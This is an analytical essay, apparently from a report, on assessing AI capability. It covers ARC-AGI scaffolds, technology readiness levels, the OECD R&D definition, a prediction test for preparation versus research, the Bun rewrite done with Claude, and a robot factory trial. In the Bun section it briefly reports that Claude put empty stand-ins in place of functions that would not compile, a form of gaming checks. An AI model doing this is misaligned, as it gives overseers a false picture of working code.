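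Readers can easily mix up results from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a large improvement in two months, but the earlier comparison overstated it by 37 points because the two scores came from different software.

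#### Scaffolds made for the games

The Provider Adapter addresses OpenAI's objection because its features are not specific to ARC. But people who build scaffolds for their own work want to know what a model can do with a scaffold built for that work, and the adapter doesn't show that. An insurance company that processes a million claims a year has good reason to build a scaffold for claims, whether or not the scaffold can also play games.

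ARC Prize accepts that such scaffolds are economically valuable, but keeps them off its main leaderboard. Under its current policy, it tests widely used commercial models on hidden tasks, with no additional tools by default. Other systems go on a separate Community Leaderboard, which allows custom scaffolds. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these entries, but it may verify exceptional open-source ones on hidden tasks.

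Scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show how much the freedom to build anything can matter. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a version of the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw scored 5.2%, even with memory and tools for running code. A scaffold that the foundation had given as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3%. These figures illustrate why an open leaderboard based on public tasks cannot measure general ability, though they don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

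In the foundation's annual competition, entrants can build any system they like for the benchmark, but it must run offline on limited hardware and is tested on hidden tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, in which an open model tests ideas about each game and saves confirmed rules and reusable code in files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training.

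According to Faisal, the winning entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and the winner for ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Purpose-built systems can therefore do well on new tasks from the same benchmark, which makes the foundation's conclusion from the Duke experiment look too pessimistic. These scores are weak evidence about tasks outside ARC, so the systems meet the whole-test standard, but it is unclear whether they meet the whole-ability standard.

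Some models now build the specialized tools themselves. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Each program is useless outside that game, but a system that can write such programs for any new game is general. The whole-ability standard should therefore count preparation the system itself does during the test and exclude any that people did for that test beforehand.

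### Readiness against generality

The ARC results give separate scores for narrow and broad systems. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) plots both kinds of system on one chart. The horizontal axis shows how general a version of a technology is, and the vertical axis shows how ready it is, on a nine-step scale from basic research to proven everyday use. Narrow versions tend to be near the top and general versions near the bottom.

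Like a score on fixed questions, readiness can only stay level or fall as the scope widens, since a car that is ready to drive anywhere is also ready to drive in Phoenix. How steeply readiness falls is therefore the useful information, because a steep fall means that success in a narrow setting is weak evidence of success in a broad one.

Self-driving cars, one of their examples, show this. At the time, driver aids such as adaptive cruise control were ordinary products, while a car that could drive itself anywhere was still a research goal. The car industry's scale of automation has two levels at which no human needs to take over, and they differ only in scope. A Level 4 car drives itself only under set conditions, such as within one city, while a Level 5 car drives itself wherever a person could.

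Level 4, the narrower of these two versions, is in commercial use in 2026. Waymo sells rides in driverless cars in several US cities, only within defined service areas. No company sells a Level 5 car. So the line on the chart has risen at Level 4 but remains low at Level 5.

Waymo expands one city at a time, and its preparation for each city includes mapping the streets. An assessor who allows a year of preparation and asks about one large American city could reasonably say that AI can drive there, even if Waymo doesn't operate there yet. An assessor who requires one system that can drive in every city without further preparation would have to say that AI can't do this.

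## Where adaptation becomes research, and where capability becomes deployment

Waymo's engineers have mapped several cities and can estimate how much work the next one will take, so an assessor can reasonably count that work as preparation. Nobody can give a similar estimate for a car that drives itself everywhere, because researchers still have to find out how to build one. A counting rule has to separate preparation from research. It also has to separate capability from deployment, because a car that can drive in a city may still have no permit and no paying passengers there.

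### What counts as research

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) gives governments a common definition of research and development (R&D) so they can measure how much their countries spend on it. The definition covers three types of work. Basic research seeks new knowledge without any particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge from research and practice to create or improve products and processes, and adds some new knowledge along the way. In the manual's chemistry example, studying a class of reactions is basic research, optimizing one reaction to make a useful polymer is applied research, and scaling up the optimized process is experimental development.

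Work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Much of the preparation described so far would not count as novel. The manual excludes writing business software with known methods and existing tools. It also excludes customizing a product for a particular use, unless this adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program.

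The OECD's rule for its adult skills test excluded inventing a new kind of system, so it clearly excluded applied research. It was less clear about experimental development, which can start from published techniques and still run into unforeseen problems.

Uncertainty is the most useful of the five criteria here, because it concerns the same things as a preparation budget. According to the OECD, nobody can precisely determine the outcome, cost and duration of an R&D project at its start. A prototype that tests a risky technical idea is therefore R&D, while a pre-production unit built to obtain a safety certificate is not. Designing a standard building involves little uncertainty, but adding unusual features makes the time and cost harder to predict.

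The manual doesn't present the line as sharp. For defense and aerospace products, it leaves the decision about where experimental development ends to "engineering judgement". For new drugs, the three phases of clinical trials before approval count as R&D by convention, and later trials usually don't. AI systems have no such standard phases, so an assessor has to rely on judgment.

### Nine levels of readiness

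Technology readiness levels divide the path from research to use into finer steps. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale, which had seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted the current nine-level scale in the 1990s. The table paraphrases the definitions in the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* and applies them to the invented form reader.

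| Level | What engineers have achieved | The form reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Researchers publish a method for recognizing handwriting |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | Someone proposes using it on tax forms and tries it on artificial data |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the critical functions work | A program reads single boxes in a laboratory |
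| 4 | Tested the components together in a laboratory | One component finds the boxes and another reads them |
| 5 | Tested the components in a relevant environment | The whole program reads realistic scans in a simulated tax office |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype handles a full-size batch and partly connects to the office's software |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | A prototype reads real returns in one office |
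| 8 | Completed the system and tested it for its intended use | The final version has manuals, training material and no known serious bugs |
| 9 | Operated the system successfully | The office has used it for a tax season |

Most of the techniques that the OECD's experts considered had reached about level 3 or 4, since researchers had shown that they worked in experiments. The experts then had to imagine a system at about level 5 or 6, which would have to answer realistic questions but wouldn't have to work in an actual office.

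A technology's level doesn't indicate how hard the next one will be to reach. Two technologies can both be at level 4 even if one needs a month of programming to reach level 5 and the other will never reach it. But to complete each of levels 4 to 8, engineers must document that test results agree with what their analysis predicted. A team that keeps getting surprising results does not yet understand the technology well enough to move up.

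### A test based on predictions

The manual's criterion of uncertainty can serve as a test for counting rules: work counts as preparation if competent engineers could predict its success, cost and duration beforehand. Let $q$ be the score of the finished system, $q^*$ the score it needs, $C$ the cost and $T$ the duration. Let $K_t$ be what competent engineers know at date $t$. Then the work counts as preparation if

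$$P(q \ge q^*,\ C \le B,\ T \le H \mid K_t) \ge \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the level of confidence that the assessor requires, such as 80%. Some tolerance is necessary because routine software projects often run late too. If $\theta$ were 100%, almost all engineering would count as research.

The test is stricter than the definition of $R$, which is the score of the best system a team *could* build within the budget, even if only by luck. If a project has a 5% chance of producing a system that scores 90%, that system belongs to $F(t, B, H)$, but a sensible engineer wouldn't promise it to a client.

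A project can be predictable even when its individual steps are not. Suppose each attempt at fine-tuning has a 30% chance of working and costs USD 50,000. A team with USD 500,000 can make ten attempts, and the earlier formula for independent attempts gives about a 97% chance that at least one works. But if the attempts would all fail for the same reason, for example because the model can't read faint handwriting, the tenth is no more likely to work than the first.

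### Three cases

Suppose a company has fine-tuned its form reader for 20 kinds of form, and in 18 cases the reader reached 95% accuracy within three months and for less than USD 100,000. A reasonable estimate of the chance of success on the next form is 90%, so the work counts as preparation. If the tax office wants 99.5% accuracy, which the company has reached in only five of the 20 cases, the estimate drops to 25% and the same kind of work no longer counts. Whether something is preparation can therefore depend on the required score as well as the technique.

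**Joining several specialized systems.** For the numeracy test, one of the OECD's experts suggested training a system for each type of question and a classifier to send each question to the right system. Engineers could predict the combined score fairly well from the accuracy of each part. If the classifier chooses correctly 95% of the time, each system answers 90% of its own type of question correctly, and a question sent to the wrong system always fails, the combined system would score about 86%. This design should pass the test if the team can get enough examples.

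Other combinations are much less predictable. The OECD notes that joining several routine software projects can create technical uncertainty that only R&D can resolve. Its aerospace example is a fighter aircraft that needs a large program of test flights because nobody has combined its already developed components in that setting. One expert's proposal to use separate components for language understanding, analogical reasoning and image processing was closer to this case. The components would have had to exchange partial results, and no earlier project had shown how well that would work across a whole numeracy test.

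**Building a multimodal system in 2021.** Some of the low raters had such a system in mind for the numeracy test. With a budget of USD 1 million, this project fails the prediction test. Even the optimists about a general literacy system wanted more than ten times as much, and a system that also handled images was unlikely to be cheaper. With a much larger budget, the answer is less clear. The experts disagreed so strongly about whether money and known techniques would be enough that an assessor can't report that engineers could predict success, although a particular team might have been right to expect it.

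### The problem of hindsight

In March 2023, about 15 months after the OECD's first round, OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that could take in images as well as text. This shows that a company with far more than USD 1 million could build a multimodal system. It doesn't show that building one in 2021 was only a matter of engineering, because success may have looked unlikely then, and OpenAI may have relied on techniques that were still unpublished in 2021.

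To apply the test fairly, an assessor needs predictions that engineers made before they knew the result. One comes from a May 2026 project in which Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. During the work, he commented on the forum Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The translation succeeded, and Sumner merged it into Bun's main code 11 days after starting.

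The comment is better evidence than a later recollection, though it isn't a purely technical forecast. Sumner was answering critics and wanted to know whether the new code would be fast and maintainable, so the code might have been thrown out even if it worked. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the later account, also says that Sumner did not expect success at first, but it gives two different moments for the change of mind. In one passage, Sumner decided to merge the code a few days in, when much of it began to pass Bun's tests. In another, the rewrite first felt as if it would work about a week in, when every test passed on Linux, so even the person in charge can find it hard to reconstruct when success became predictable.

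By the test, the translation was not preparation when it began. A similar project a month later had a much better claim to be preparation, because engineers could cite Bun as a precedent. The boundary can therefore move without any new technique, when someone tries a known one and publishes the result.

The test also depends on who counts as a competent engineer. In May 2026, Sumner was using a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released, so most outside experts could not have made an informed prediction. If laboratories keep their best results private, a panel of outsiders will classify as research some work that the laboratories' staff consider routine.

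### When AI does the engineering

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies worked through as a list.

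At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the run would have cost about USD 165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody tested his estimate by having engineers do the same work. But the size of the program, the dates and the test results are much less open to dispute.

Sumner could trust so much machine-written code largely because tests could check it automatically. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language the translation did not affect. The USD 165,000 doesn't include the years people spent writing those tests. A tax office that wants a form reader may have no such suite and would still have to pay clerks to label several thousand forms correctly.

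AI engineering moves the boundary between preparation and research in two ways. It brings more known work within a given budget, and it makes uncertain work quick enough to try. The plan was to spend a week finding out whether a rewrite would work, so Sumner did not have to persuade anyone beforehand that a year-long rewrite would succeed. Engineers' predictions of difficulty also become less reliable for a while, because they are based on projects that people carried out by hand.

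The manual's definition of R&D doesn't help much here. It requires a researcher's contribution, because the OECD considers human input inherent to creativity. If AI agents made a scientific discovery entirely on their own, their work would not be R&D, however novel and uncertain it was. An assessor who treated everything outside R&D as preparation would have to count the discovery as routine engineering. The prediction test avoids this result because it doesn't depend on who does the work.

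### What USD 1 million buys now

In a 2018 article for Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott described the OECD's allowance as a year's work by several people, costing no more than USD 1 million, and compared it to what a large company might spend to automate reading tasks that its staff perform often. At the time, a year's work by several people and USD 1 million were roughly the same amount of engineering, but they no longer are.

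If an engineer costs USD 250,000 a year, then by Sumner's estimate translating Bun by hand would have cost USD 750,000 and taken a year. The OECD's budget would have covered one such project.

| | By hand | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one translation | USD 750,000 | USD 165,000, plus about USD 10,000 for the engineer |
| Duration | 1 year | 11 days |
| Translations for USD 1 million | 1 | 5 |
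| Translations one after another in a year | 1 | 33 |

The money now buys about five times as much of this kind of work, and the time needed has fallen by a factor of about 33. A team with USD 1 million would spend it in about two months, so the one-year limit would hardly matter. These ratios apply to translating a well-tested program. Work that depends on collecting new data, running clinical tests or waiting for a tax season may still reach the one-year limit before the money runs out.

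If a panel keeps the USD 1 million fixed, its ratings will therefore rise both because techniques improve and because engineering with the same techniques gets cheaper. Both matter to a ministry, because a system that has become affordable can reach workplaces sooner. But cheaper engineering distorts the comparison for a researcher who wants to know how much the techniques themselves have improved. Fixing the number of people instead would not solve this, because several engineers with AI agents can build much more in a year than the same number could in 2016.

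### Systems that prepare themselves

Suppose a tax office gives a released AI agent a folder of forms and tells it to extract the figures. The agent labels some examples, trains a small model overnight to read the forms, and uses it to process the rest. The computing costs USD 2,000. No human engineer was involved, so it is unclear whether the result is as-released or prepared capability.

The main argument for calling it as-released is that the customer received exactly what the maker supplies. The ability to build a tool belongs to the agent, as a carpenter's skill includes making a jig for an unusual cut. Any office could get the same result without hiring engineers, which is usually what a government wants to know about a released product. It would also be odd for an assessor to give a model full credit for reasoning at length before answering but deny the agent credit for writing a program.

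The argument for calling it prepared is that it took a night's work and USD 2,000 of computing before the first form came back. If such spending doesn't count, an as-released rating could assume any amount of it, and a run like Bun's would have a preparation budget of zero as long as the instructions were short enough. The agent also leaves a reader that the office can reuse next year, which looks much more like the product of an engineering project than an answer. The same is true of the scaffolds that strong models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini in Qian and colleagues' experiment.

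The first answer seems better when the agent starts only after it receives the task and nobody helps it, as with the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the maze game. The work is then part of the system's performance, and the USD 2,000 is a cost of running it. But a rating that leaves out this cost would mislead an office that expected an answer in seconds. If someone has the agent build the reader before the test, the work is ordinary preparation, whether a person or an AI does it. Bun belongs in this second group, because Sumner designed the process, watched its output for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when Claude went wrong. For example, Claude at one point put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile.

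A system can get credit for research it does itself during the test. Freezing the techniques at date $t$ excludes methods that other people invent later. But if a system that exists at that date invents a method while solving a problem, the invention is part of what the system can do. The prediction test then applies to the system's results, because an assessor needs to know whether it will succeed again on the next problem.

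### From capability to deployment

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that takes in images and instructions and produces robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable model for controlling robots. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the whole task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

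Google's robots handled parts on real lines in Mercedes-Benz factories in a proof-of-concept trial. The headline of Simões (2026), *Robôs da Google já trabalham nas fábricas da Mercedes-Benz* ("Google's robots already work in Mercedes-Benz factories"), omits that it was a proof of concept. On NASA's scale, the trial comes closest to level 7, a prototype in its operational environment, and only for sorting brackets. Levels 8 and 9 would require a finished system and a record of regular operation.

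The trial is also an example of prepared capability. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of post-training had improved performance significantly, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. An assessor can count this result if the assessment allows a year of preparation, but not if it covers only the released model.

#### Reliability and integration

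The 96% is hard to interpret because, according to 宋, the companies did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as a success. If a container needs ten brackets and the robot places each one correctly 96% of the time, it fills about 66% of containers without a mistake. If the 96% refers to whole containers, the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

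Either figure could be good enough for a demonstration and too low for a factory, depending on the consequences of a mistake. The robot may still be useful if a worker can correct a misplaced bracket in a few seconds, but even one failure in 250 may be too many if a missing bracket stops the line.

Bun shows how a system can pass a demanding test and still fail in use. Its translated code passed every check on all six platforms, but users and developers then found 19 faults from the translation. One involved a command that Rust keeps in test versions of a program but removes from finished ones, so a feature for updating web pages worked in testing and broke in the finished version. The team has fixed all 19 known faults.

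Sumner treated merging the code and releasing it as separate decisions. In mid-May, he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to give every user the rewritten version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new version on June 17. Willison (2026), a software developer, later examined an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet generally available. Deployment can therefore begin in one product while most users still have the old system.

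#### Cost, regulation and adoption

A reliable system may still be too expensive, as the study of computer vision tasks found for most of the wages it examined. It may also be illegal to sell or use. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, and that many robots able to run Google's software come from China. Such a ban could delay the software's use in American factories without making the software less capable. An assessor who lowered the capability rating because of the ban would have to raise it again if the ban were lifted.

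When presenting the pilot's results in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott noted that adoption often takes a decade or more even without such obstacles, because companies need time to learn about a technology, refine it for their own applications and invest in it on a large scale. A preparation budget pays for the refinement, so the OECD's rule includes only some of the work that slows adoption.

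Bun went from a successful test to use in a major product, Claude Code, in about five weeks. But Anthropic owned both programs, and Claude Code's users didn't have to change how they worked. According to Sumner, barely anyone noticed. A car factory that adopts humanoid robots has to buy machines, rearrange its lines, train staff and decide who is responsible when a robot hurts someone. Cheaper engineering can shorten the time spent on refinement, but it speeds up these other steps much less.
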